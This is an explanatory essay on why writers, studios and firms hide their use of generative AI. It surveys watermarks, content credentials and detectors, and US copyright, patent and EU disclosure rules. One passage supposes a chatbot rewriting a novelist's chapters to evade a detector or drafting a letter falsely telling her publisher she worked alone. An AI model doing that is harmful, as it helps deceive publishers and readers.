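# Why people and firms hide the use of AI, and what hiding does to watermarks and content credentials

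## What it means to hide AI use, and how AI use can be shown

Writers, film studios and others use generative AI to produce text, pictures, sound and video for work they publish or sell. Some disclose this, while others don't mention it or actively conceal it, because audiences and copyright offices often treat a work less favourably when they know AI helped make it. AI companies have begun to mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it later, which gives anyone who wants to hide AI use a reason to avoid or remove the marks.

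An early public quarrel over AI use concerned the opening credits of *Secret Invasion*, a Marvel series about shape-shifting aliens who pass as human. The series premiered on Disney+ on 21 June 2023, and its opening showed green, slowly deforming faces and skylines. Ali Selim, its director and executive producer, told the website Polygon that the effects company Method Studios had used AI to make the credits. He said he understood little of the technique. Gizmodo's *Secret Invasion Uses AI for Its Opening Credits* relays his account that the computer "would go off and do something" and the team would then alter the result with new prompts.

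Viewers objected the same day. VentureBeat (2023) collected posts that called the titles ugly and repulsive. In another post it collected, Jeff Simpson, a concept artist who said he had spent almost half a year on the series, called AI "designed solely to eliminate artists careers". Hollywood's writers had been on strike for more than seven weeks by then, partly over AI. Method Studios responded with a statement that AI was "just one tool among the array of toolsets our artists used" and had replaced no artist's job. The law review article *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, which opens with the case, attributes that statement to Marvel and treats it as a retreat from Selim's admission, but TVLine's *Secret Invasion's Opening Credits, Created With AI, Cost 'No Artists' Jobs'* makes clear that it came from Method Studios.

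Little about the use of AI was hidden in this case. The end credits listed eight Method Studios employees, one of them an AI Technical Director, so anyone who read them could see that AI had been involved. Method Studios later contested how much the AI had done.

### Four acts that look alike from outside

Selim's interview was a disclosure because it told an audience that AI had a part in the work. Telling a platform or an authority also counts. If the credits had given eight names without job titles and Selim had talked only about the music, that would have been non-disclosure, which means saying nothing about AI involvement, whatever the reason. The reason can be innocent. Perhaps nobody asked, or the team thought of the tool as one more piece of software. If somebody with the strike in mind had deleted "AI" from the technical director's title, that would have been concealment, which covers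 both deliberate silence and any step that keeps others from finding out. If a spokesman had told reporters that artists drew every frame by hand, that would have been a false denial.

A missing label doesn't show why a writer didn't disclose AI use. A researcher who finds AI-written passages in a thousand unlabelled articles has counted cases of non-disclosure. To learn how many of them are concealment, the researcher must find out what the writers knew and intended.

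People also disagree about whether silence wrongs anybody. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* acknowledges that the law has never required makers to reveal exactly how they made a work, and that readers can't sue a celebrity for failing to mention a ghostwriter. The article argues that AI is different because growing evidence shows that consumers prefer human-made art and consider silence about AI deceptive, and because part of art's social value is that it connects people. The deception argument depends on audience expectations, which can change. If readers came to assume that every novel was written with a chatbot's help, silence would mislead few of them. The argument about human connection would still hold, and it wouldn't count against ghostwriting, since a ghostwritten memoir still connects the reader with a human writer. There is no similar dispute about false denial, because it is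 untrue whatever the audience expected.

### How much of the work AI did

A novelist might write a manuscript herself, paste each chapter into a chatbot for polishing, and illustrate the book by typing descriptions into an image generator and keeping the results she likes. Both the text and the pictures have AI involvement, meaning any part that a generative AI system plays in making a work, though to very different degrees.

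At the low end of the scale, a chatbot corrects spelling and grammar. Further up, it rephrases sentences whose content the author has already decided, then drafts scenes from her outline for her to revise. At the top, it writes the whole book from a one-line request. Her text belongs near the bottom, although polishing has no clear limit, and a chatbot told to make a chapter flow may replace most of the wording while leaving the plot alone. Her pictures belong near the top because the machine drew them, though she chose the subjects and made the selection.

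*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* distinguishes authoring, where AI generates something at the creative heart of a work, from merely assistive use. The polished chapters count as assistive use. The pictures are harder to classify, because a reader may see a dozen illustrations in a long novel as decoration, while the same drawings would be central to a picture book for small children. Copyright's human authorship requirement limits protection to what a human being created, so it can also treat the text and the pictures differently.

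AI can be involved in a work to different degrees, so disclosure can be more or less candid. "Made with AI" on the book's cover would be true but would give a wrong idea of the prose. "Edited with the help of AI" would describe the prose accurately but leave out the pictures, and if the author chose the phrase for that reason, she would be using a true statement to conceal something. The dispute over *Secret Invasion* was also about how much AI had been involved. TVLine noted that some critics imagined someone had pushed a button and let the AI do the rest, whereas Method Studios said it had used a custom AI tool for the characters' attributes and movements and conventional techniques for everything else. Outsiders could not check either account.

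### Watermarks

If the novelist says nothing, a reader can look for a watermark, a signal that the provider (the company that offers the AI system) builds into the content. It is too faint for people to notice but regular enough for software to detect. Many image generators start from random visual noise and gradually refine it into a picture, and *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes a method that plants a fixed pattern in that noise. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is embedded in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of sound. It can therefore survive a screenshot, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

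The signal in text has to lie in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then draws one at random. According to OpenAI, its text watermark, textGrain, prepares several altered sets of probabilities, which average out to the original ones, and uses a secret key to select the set for each draw.

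In an invented example, a model is equally likely to write "grey" or "pale". The watermark raises the chance of one word to 80 per cent, and a key determines which. The sentence looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can count how often the text uses the favoured word. In 200 such choices, an unmarked text would use it about 100 times and a watermarked text about 160 times, a gap that chance almost never produces. In ten choices, the expected counts are 5 and 8, and an unmarked text would reach 8 or more about once in 18 tries.

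Short passages are hard to watermark, and so is any text that leaves the model little choice of words. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, observe that stories typically take a stronger mark than computer code. They also stress that detection yields a probability, which is how likely such a text would be if it had no watermark.

A watermark is useful only if the AI provider inserts it and lets others check for it. The user does not have to cooperate, though heavy editing can make the watermark unreadable. Google opened a public SynthID checker in October 2026, which according to Rijo recognises marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. OpenAI lets anyone check an image or sound file, but limits its text detector to approved research and academic institutions. It watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, and leaves business customers who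 build on its models to turn on text watermarking themselves.

A detected mark is good evidence, with very rare false alarms, that a participating company's tool processed the file, but it does not show how much the tool did. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a mark means that Google's models created or edited "all or part" of the picture. OpenAI adds that a mark does not reveal whether the model was working on something the user had uploaded. If the novelist had painted her illustrations by hand and asked ChatGPT to tidy the backgrounds, a checker could return the same result as for pictures generated outright. Her chapters may carry no detectable mark, because a model that returns supplied text almost unchanged chooses few words.

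A missing mark proves very little about whether AI made a picture. The picture may come from a generator that adds no mark, or from a time before its provider began marking, or cropping and compression may have removed the signal. Google's help page says that a file without a detected SynthID mark did not come from Google's AI, but this is unreliable because, as the same page says, many alterations can leave a watermark undetected.

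### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file, usually under the standard of an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When the image generator finishes one of the novelist's pictures, it records which tool made it and when, and signs the record with a cryptographic key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. If she retouches the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds and signs a new entry. If she uses a program that alters the picture without updating the record, a later check returns an error. Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should break when somebody alters the content, whereas an AI watermark should survive.

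An intact credential can prove more than a watermark can. It can distinguish a hand-painted illustration with a retouched background from a generated one, provided that each program recorded its part. Camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so it can support a claim that a picture did not come from an image generator. The signature establishes who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since. Susser and colleagues say it assures that the record is accurate, but accuracy depends on the company that signed.

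For content credentials to work, the generator must write the record, every editing program and platform along the way must preserve it, and whoever finally checks it must trust the signer. A screenshot is enough to lose the record, so if the novelist lays out her book from screenshots, the credentials disappear even though she meant to hide nothing. Readers today can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing credential. Susser and colleagues argue that its absence could become suspicious only if practically all content, including human work, carried one.

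Metadata holds more information than a watermark but is easier to lose, so some providers use both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this reason for putting a signed record and a SynthID watermark in the same image. OpenAI draws no firm conclusion when its checker finds neither. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to mark their output, and the voluntary code that accompanies this duty generally asks for several layers of marking because no single technique is enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

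### AI detectors

An AI detector uses the features of a finished work to estimate whether AI made it, without relying on any mark. Pangram, a text detector, looks for patterns in features such as word choice. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector looks for statistical traces in each frame and gives the whole video a score. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, tried Nvidia's detector with mixed results.

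The method is attractive because neither the provider nor the novelist has to cooperate. But since nobody planted a signal, the detector depends on patterns that AI output happens to have. A human writer's work may share them, and developers train their systems to produce work that is statistically indistinguishable from human work. Susser and colleagues conclude that guarantees about false alarms are hard to give for detectors of this kind, though they are often possible for watermarks. The European code leaves such detection optional on the ground that it is not yet mature enough.

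A high score on the novelist's chapters would thus be a reason to ask her how she wrote them. The score may not distinguish her own heavily polished prose from machine prose she had lightly revised, and a low score would not show that she wrote without AI.

### From a penalty to a missing mark

The novelist must weigh a disclosure penalty, which is the ratings, trust or income she loses by admitting AI involvement, against an exposure penalty, which is what she loses if she does not disclose it and others find out. The disclosure penalty comes at once, while exposure may never happen, and its likelihood depends in part on the marks in her pictures. The makers of *Secret Invasion* were fairly open about using AI and met an outcry, though the outcry does not show whether they lost viewers or money. The novelist may also think hiding is wrong, or that few of her readers care, so how often makers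 hide AI use has to be observed rather than inferred from the penalties.

An author who wants to hide that her illustrations are AI-generated can strip the content credential, degrade the watermark or switch to a generator that adds neither. A provider that marks all its output may therefore lose her as a customer. Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to estimate how much AI content a whole platform carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. The estimate will be too low if the people with the most to hide are also the most likely to remove the watermark.

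She can also ask the chatbot that polished her chapters to help her hide its use. It can try to rewrite the chapters until a detector no longer flags them, or draft a letter assuring her publisher that she worked alone. If it drafted the letter, it would be helping with a false denial.

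## How copyright and patent law reward silence about AI

A novelist who registers her illustrated book with the US Copyright Office has to state who made the pictures. Copyright covers them if she drew them, but not if an image generator drew them from her descriptions, because American copyright protects only what a human created. The office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) bases this human authorship requirement on the word "author" in the Constitution and the Copyright Act, and on a line of court decisions. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to extend copyright to photographs, so far as they express the photographer's own conception. A federal appeals court later held that a monkey could not register the pictures it had taken, and that a book attributed to spirits could qualify only if humans had selected and arranged the revelations.

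She can avoid the question by not registering. Copyright arises automatically when somebody creates a work, and registration is voluntary. But according to Wang, Heald and Ge in *Creatively Misinformed*, the owner of an American work can't sue for infringement in federal court, use the Copyright Office's small-claims procedure or recover statutory damages without registering. Statutory damages are sums set by law that spare an owner from proving how much money she lost. The human authorship requirement applies to her pictures whether or not she registers them, but nobody asks about it until she files.

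### Filling in the form

*Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, had much the same make-up as the novelist's book. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. The Office registered the comic in 2022 on an application that did not exclude the pictures. It had not yet published instructions on generative AI, and its March 2023 guidance was partly a response to the case.

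Under that guidance, applicants must disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. The novelist would use the Standard Application, because the other forms have no field for excluding machine-made material. She names herself as the author and leaves out the image generator, since the Office does not want applicants to list a tool or its maker as author or co-author. She describes her own contribution in the "Author Created" field as the text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of text and pictures. She enters a phrase such as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" under "Material Excluded". If she can't tell how to divide the work, she may state that it contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact her. She then certifies that everything is correct to the best of her knowledge.

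She must exclude AI-generated content only when it is more than *de minimis*, a legal term for an amount too small to matter. The Office compares such amounts to the brief quotes and short phrases that applicants may borrow from earlier works without mentioning them. It gives no percentage or word count, and *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) restates the threshold as "an appreciable amount". Pictures made entirely by a generator are well above it. The chapters she polished with a chatbot are harder to classify. Corrected spelling is surely below the threshold, but heavier polishing may not be, and she may no longer know which sentences the chatbot wrote. Using familiar software does not exempt her. Someone who edits a picture in Photoshop remains its author, but the Office applies the authorship test again to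 edits made by Photoshop's AI features.

The Office separated the human-made parts of Kashtanova's comic from the AI-made parts after registering it. On 28 October 2022 it warned that it would cancel the registration unless it received evidence of human authorship. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, Kashtanova's lawyer replied that Midjourney was merely a tool or, failing that, that the comic deserved protection as a compilation. The Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second. In February 2023 it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one, which according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* covers the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of text and AI artwork. Reprinting the comic still infringes Kashtanova's copyright, but selling a single Midjourney picture from it as a poster does not.

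### Why more prompting does not help

The Copyright Office does not accept that the hours users often put into a generated picture make it theirs, though many users feel that they do. Its 2023 guidance compares a prompt with the instructions a client gives to a commissioned artist. If a user requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, the Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give users enough control, based on the technology then generally available. The Office could therefore reach a different conclusion if generators come to follow instructions more exactly.

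The U.S. Copyright Office says a user doesn't earn copyright in a picture by revising and resubmitting a prompt until she likes the output, because she has accepted the system's interpretation of her words. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* compares claiming copyright in such a picture to claiming it in something one has found.

The report leaves her three kinds of protection. She can claim her own work where it remains perceptible in the output, such as the lines of a pencil sketch she fed into the generator. She can also claim a creative arrangement of generated material and creative changes she makes to it. The company Invoke claimed a creative arrangement for a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. *The AI Authorship Distraction* (Cooper, 2025) reports that the Office refused to register the picture after Invoke disclosed its use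 of AI, then granted a limited registration when the company sent a sped-up video of the picture's production. Most people don't film themselves working, and an applicant without such a record would have had more trouble answering the refusal.

### Thaler and Allen

Courts have so far ruled only on the extreme case, in which nobody claims that a human was the author. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". Cleary Gottlieb's *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright* recounts that he admitted the picture lacked traditional human authorship and argued that requiring it was unconstitutional. He lost at the Copyright Office, in a district court in 2023 and in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to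 hear the case in 2026, so the appeals court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court itself has not ruled on the question.

Thaler lost on facts that he had volunteered. If he had named himself as the author and left out the algorithm, his application would have looked like anyone else's. Because he claimed no creative role, the courts did not have to decide how much a human must contribute. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* predicts that Jason Allen's case will address that question.

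Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and edited it in Photoshop, and the image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. According to Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use*, he told the Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, though he declined to reveal particular prompts, citing confidentiality. The Office was willing to protect his own edits if he excluded what Midjourney had generated. It refused his application because he would not exclude that material.

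Allen's lawsuit compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The comparison has some force because photographers also accept much that they did not arrange, but they choose the position, framing and moment, and the camera records what is there. In its *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Midjourney's own documentation shows that prompts could not control the expression in the picture. Allen asked the court in August 2025 to decide without a trial and filed a further brief in January 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared. If Allen wins, a user who steered a generator closely could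 admit using AI and keep her copyright, and she would have good reason to save and show her prompts.

### What silence keeps

In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues that producers who draw attention to AI's role endanger their copyright registration. Material without protection falls into the public domain, where anybody may copy it, so producers have a financial reason to hide AI involvement. Telling the Office about AI use can also reveal it to audiences, because the public can search the register for entries that mention AI.

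Noti-Victor adds that a work without protection can't be monetised, which is too strong. Publishers still sell Jane Austen's novels, which are out of copyright. The novelist who excludes her pictures can still sell the book and keeps the copyright in her text, but she can't stop others from using the pictures or charge them for permission. That loss matters very little for a chapter illustration, but a great deal if the picture shows a character meant to appear on toys.

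The generated pictures have no copyright, whatever the applicant writes on the form. But if she doesn't mention AI, she gets a certificate that appears to cover them. The certificate is useful because courts accept registration as initial evidence of ownership and scope, and a licensee or an alleged infringer might not question it. She can keep charging for the pictures and threatening people who copy them until somebody asks how she made them.

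That somebody is unlikely to be the Office. It receives about half a million applications a year and does not usually investigate them. As Chauvet and Mottahed explain, it generally accepts the stated facts unless they are implausible or conflict with information the Office or the public already has. In the best-known cases, it learned about the AI because the maker had talked about using it. Thaler and Invoke disclosed it themselves. The examiner knew about Allen's picture from news coverage, according to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*. Kashtanova had written about Midjourney on social media, and Manatt attributes the Office's discovery to online press accounts. The 2023 guidance also mentions applicants who did not disclose AI use on the form but named an AI tool in the title or acknowledgments of the submitted work.

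These cases can't show how often applicants succeed in hiding their use of AI, because the successful ones would not be among them. They do suggest that the Office catches applicants more easily when they talk about using AI.

### What happens when it comes out

The Copyright Office can cancel a registration if it finds that the applicant left out essential information. It canceled Kashtanova's, but this is a weak warning to others because Kashtanova still received protection for the text and the arrangement, which a candid application would have secured at the start. The omission led only to legal effort and some months of uncertainty. If applicants who are caught still get the protection they could have had by being honest, and those who aren't caught keep a broader registration, cancellation by itself gives nobody a reason to be honest. The Office might treat a deliberate omission more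 harshly now that its instructions are public. An owner who left out AI material can also correct the record by filing a supplementary registration.

A court can do more damage, because section 411(b) of the Copyright Act lets it disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Copyright Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. A litigant who alleges this can have the court ask the head of the Office whether it would have refused. If the court disregarded the novelist's registration, she could not sue on it, and if she had to register again, she might lose the statutory damages that depend on early registration.

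Both conditions give her room to argue. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court required actual awareness or wilful blindness and held that an honest mistake of law excuses an applicant just as a mistake of fact does. On refusal, she would cite Kashtanova, whose text and arrangement the Office was willing to register. Her opponent would cite Allen, whose whole application the Office refused because he would not exclude the AI material.

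Section 506(e) makes it a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application. The maximum fine is $2,500, a trivial sum for a film studio. The offence requires a false representation, so silence is treated differently from a false denial. A novelist who claims only her text and doesn't mention the pictures has perhaps omitted something she should have disclosed. If she enters "text and artwork" as her own creation, she has told the Office that a human made the pictures. An applicant who wants the certificate to cover the pictures can't just stay silent, because she has to claim them as her own creation.

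The greater danger is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. In a copyright case, the court sets aside the parts of a work that nobody can own, such as ideas, facts and AI-generated text, and asks whether the defendant copied the rest. A judge can recognise an idea by reading the work but can't recognise generated text that way. Noti-Victor (2026) therefore argues in *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI* that courts will have to examine the prompts, outputs and edits behind the work. He expects the cost of discovery to rise sharply and quick dismissals to become nearly impossible.

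A copyright owner who sues risks having to disclose some of its own use of AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for infringement, and a federal magistrate judge ordered them to hand over some data about their AI use, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged.

A copyright owner risks having to reveal her prompts only if she sues. Someone who sells an e-book for three dollars and never sues a copier may never be asked for them, but a studio whose business depends on defending its characters has to expect the request. Silence is therefore safest for works of little value, where the registration certificate is also worth least, and riskier where the copyright is worth fighting over. Noti-Victor proposes that plaintiffs who can't produce records of how they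 made a work should have to prove a closer resemblance between it and the alleged copy. This rule would put owners without records at a disadvantage even if nobody could prove that they had used AI.

### Applicants who do not know the rule

This calculation assumes that applicants know what they are supposed to disclose. Wang and colleagues collected 3,317 Reddit posts from 2023 that contained the words "copyright" and "regist", removed advertisements, duplicates and irrelevant posts, and coded the rest by hand. Of 202 posts about American law, 55 per cent showed uncertainty about registration, usually by asking a question, and 17 per cent contained a mistake. People asked most often how to register. Their most common mistakes were about what copyright can protect, such as the belief that it covers ideas.

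People post questions because they don't know the answer, so these percentages overstate confusion among creators at large. The study also offers no direct evidence about the AI rule. The researchers set aside 115 posts on AI and registration for another article, about a fifth of those that remained after the cleaning, and most of 2023 came after the new guidance. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that all non-disclosure is deliberate. If many creators are unsure how to register, some of the applicants who fail to mention AI have probably never heard that they should. Under *Unicolors*, that ignorance may also be a defence, though a publisher with a legal department can't easily claim it.

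### Raising the price, or dropping the rule

Noti-Victor wants to deter hiding through copyright misuse, a rarely used doctrine under which a court refuses to enforce a copyright whose owner has abused it. One recognised abuse is claiming ownership of material that belongs to the public. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* he argues that an owner who presents generated material as human work does this. In his account, a finding of misuse would stop the owner from enforcing the copyright, even in the parts that a human wrote. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026) instead describes misuse as something for which plaintiffs could sue.

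The novelist would then keep her text if she excluded the pictures at the start. If she claimed them and a court found misuse, she would be unable to enforce her rights even in the text. Kashtanova, the comic's author, faced no such penalty and lost only what the law had never protected. But imposing the penalty would still take a lawsuit and a defendant with the money to investigate. It could also severely punish someone who misunderstood the form, unless courts reserved it for deliberate claims. Noti-Victor also looks to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for enforcement.

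Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and experimental musician who uses generative tools, thinks the rule itself is the mistake. He bases much of his case on how musicians work. He imagines a group of friends who meet every week, generate sounds, remix them, play them again on ordinary instruments and save everything in one folder. When they decide months later to release some of it, nobody remembers which tracks contain generated material, so they can't fill in the form truthfully, and the easiest answer is that no AI was involved.

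Cooper argues that no way of applying the rule solves the problem. If the Office presumed that AI had made any work of unclear origin, it would breach the Berne Convention, the treaty under which copyright arises without formalities. If it presumes human authorship until someone proves otherwise, as it did with *Zarya*, artists can keep their rights by keeping quiet. Those who use AI inventively and want to talk about it then have to choose between publicity and protection. Those who use it only to save time lose nothing, since they never meant to mention it. He argues that technical marks would not solve the problem either, because even a watermark that nobody could remove would not show how much musicians had changed a sound after generating it. And if protection depended on such marks, developers would gain customers by offering tools without them.

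He would drop the separate test for AI and protect any work that is plainly original and has a clear human claimant. *Stay Original* (Sng, 2025) similarly proposes that the Office change its disclosure requirement and look at originality rather than authorship.

Cooper is persuasive about the incentive, but less so when he argues that checking is impossible. The Office did separate the human and machine parts of *Zarya* and *American Cheese* once it had an account of how each was made, and parties to lawsuits can obtain records that examiners never see. Courts also decide other questions that can't be settled from the finished work alone, such as which of two co-writers wrote a chorus. But nobody can check half a million applications a year this way. Cooper's remedy, full protection for generated works, would also let a company produce millions of pictures and hold exclusive rights in all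 of them. He acknowledges this problem and suggests that courts would have to reconsider how similar two works must be before one infringes the other.

### Britain and China

British law comes close to what Cooper wants. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating them as the author. The TMCA's *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art* concludes that AI pictures could presumably qualify, though it may be hard to tell whether the novelist who typed the prompts or the company that built the generator made the arrangements. Britain also has no copyright register, so the novelist would have no application form on which to hide her use of AI.

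The British rule still leaves owners a reason to play down AI. A computer-generated work is protected for 50 years after it is made, while an ordinary literary or artistic work is protected for the author's life plus 70 years. An owner who could pass off a generated picture as her own drawing would gain decades of protection. The rule may be abolished, an option the government raised in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

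The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a picture made with an AI generator was eligible for copyright. The maker had entered more than a hundred prompts, and the court found the originality and "intellectual achievement" that Chinese law requires. Cooper notes that the court relied on a detailed account of how the picture was made. But in a case reported in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant could not produce adequate records of the creative process.

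Under the Beijing approach, a user who admits to using AI and documents her choices can win, so she has less to gain from hiding it. Under American law, those records help her only if they show work of her own beyond the prompts. A creator who sells in both countries faces an awkward choice, because the prompts that support her claim in Beijing could be used against her in the United States.

### Patents

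Stephen Thaler also tried to patent two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that hears American patent cases held that an inventor must be a natural person. The test for inventorship is conception, which courts define as forming in one's own mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

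In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It required a human to contribute significantly to every claim, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers, and it judged those contributions by the test courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. The USPTO replaced that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary test of conception. It uses the joint-inventor test only to assess the contributions of several humans.

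The new approach leaves a hard case open, even though it sounds more generous. Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that might block a certain protein. The model proposes forty, she makes them all, and one works. If she had already worked out the structure and used the model to check it, she conceived the molecule. If the structure came from the model, she may have recognised its value without conceiving it, and calling the model a tool doesn't change that. Under the 2024 guidance she could at least have argued that her experiments were a significant contribution.

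A patent application has no equivalent of the "Material Excluded" field. The chemist must name the human inventors, and the USPTO ordinarily presumes that she has named the right ones, but she does not have to report that she used AI. American patent law also provides that how someone arrived at an invention does not count against its patentability. A discovery made in minutes with a model can therefore qualify as readily as one that took a laboratory years, as long as it has a human inventor.

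Patent law limits how much she can keep silent about. Each inventor signs a declaration that she believes she is an original inventor of what the application claims, and a wilful falsehood can bring up to five years in prison. Applicants must also tell the USPTO whatever they know to be material to patentability, which would include evidence that no human conceived a claim. If they withhold such evidence intending to deceive, a court can hold the entire patent unenforceable, including the claims that humans did conceive. Noti-Victor hopes to achieve something similar through copyright misuse, but the patent doctrine is well established and defendants raise it often.

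Patent lawyers advise firms to keep dated records of who framed the problem, what they asked the system, what it returned, and what people then selected, changed or tested. Ideally the records connect a named person with each claim. Records that show how a person developed the idea help protect the patent, but an opponent can demand them in court, and any evidence in them that the idea came from the machine can invalidate a claim. A firm therefore has a reason to record its chemists' thinking in detail and the model's part more sparingly.

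For ordinary use of AI, patent law rewards silence more than copyright law does, because a patent applicant can say nothing about it and still receive full protection without breaking any rule. The novelist has to give up her claim to the pictures or make a doubtful statement about them. In the rarer case where a machine supplied the whole idea, the chemist has more to gain from hiding it than the novelist does, because an honest answer could lose her the whole claim rather than narrow it. Hiding it is also riskier for her, since a valuable drug patent is likely to end up in court, where the other side can question her under oath about how she thought of the molecule.

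## What disclosure rules demand and what breaking them costs

The Copyright Office asks about AI only when somebody wants to register a work. Other rules require AI companies, advertisers or publishers to disclose AI involvement even if nobody claims rights in the work. The broadest is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but it requires little of the novelist if she publishes her illustrated book in Europe. She doesn't have to label the fiction, and she has to label the pictures only if readers could mistake them for pictures of real people, places or events. The company that runs the image generator has to mark the pictures, but in a form that only software can read.

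### Article 50 in December 2026

The provider's duty to mark covers sound, images, video and text. It doesn't apply where the system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged, so a chatbot that corrects the novelist's commas may not have to add a mark. A deployer, meaning a person or body that uses AI professionally, must put a noticeable label on deepfakes and certain texts. Somebody who makes a fake video of a friend as a private joke isn't a deployer, so they have no labelling duty under the Act.

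All of this now applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed much of the Act but postponed only one part of Article 50, the marking duty for generators already on the market. The grace period for these generators ended on schedule on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Deployers got no extra time and have had to label since 2 August. The longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

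Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026), deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August, but they must label texts published on or after that date, even if AI wrote them earlier. A deployer who doesn't want to label a video therefore has a reason to claim it dates from July, which viewers can't easily disprove. The publication date of a text is much harder to fake.

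The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In the Commission's examples, a picture of two real footballers outside a place such as a stadium counts, as does a podcast that clones its presenters' voices. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement do not count. An advertiser doesn't have to label a real car shown against a generated landscape unless AI makes the car look better than it is. The deployer must consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and elderly people who may be easier to fool.

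People must be able to notice the label without special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's embedded watermark. A line in the terms of use isn't enough either.

Films, satire and other evidently creative works carry a lighter duty to disclose. A studio that makes a living actor look thirty years younger, or recreates a dead one, must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary duty applies. Generated backgrounds and special effects usually fall outside the definition of a deepfake. The green, deforming faces in the credits of *Secret Invasion* probably would too, because few viewers would take them for footage of real people. If so, European law would not have required the studio to disclose them.

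### Text that a human has reviewed

A text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. The rule covers a listed company's AI-edited report to investors and an AI summary of a newspaper article on a town council's decision. It doesn't cover fantasy novels, most product descriptions or a consultant's advice to a client.

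Even a text on politics needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For this exemption, the European Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and, at the very least, check the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and neither does having a second AI system edit the work of the first. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has approved the text. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to reach them.

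Suppose a news site publishes 200 generated articles a day. At half an hour each, proper checks would take 100 hours of staff time. Skimming each article for two minutes would take one editor less than seven hours. Labelling them would take almost no work but might put readers off. As long as nobody investigates, the site does best by skimming the articles and calling that a review. The guidelines rule this out, but a reader can't tell whether an editor spent thirty minutes on an article or two. An authority could probably find out by asking for the staff rota.

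The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a competent check makes a machine's errors less likely to mislead the public. But it doesn't help readers who want to know who wrote the text. A publisher can legally run an unlabelled article on climate policy whether a journalist wrote it or a chatbot wrote it and a careful editor checked it.

### European fines and the code of practice

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office enforces the marking duty where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone.

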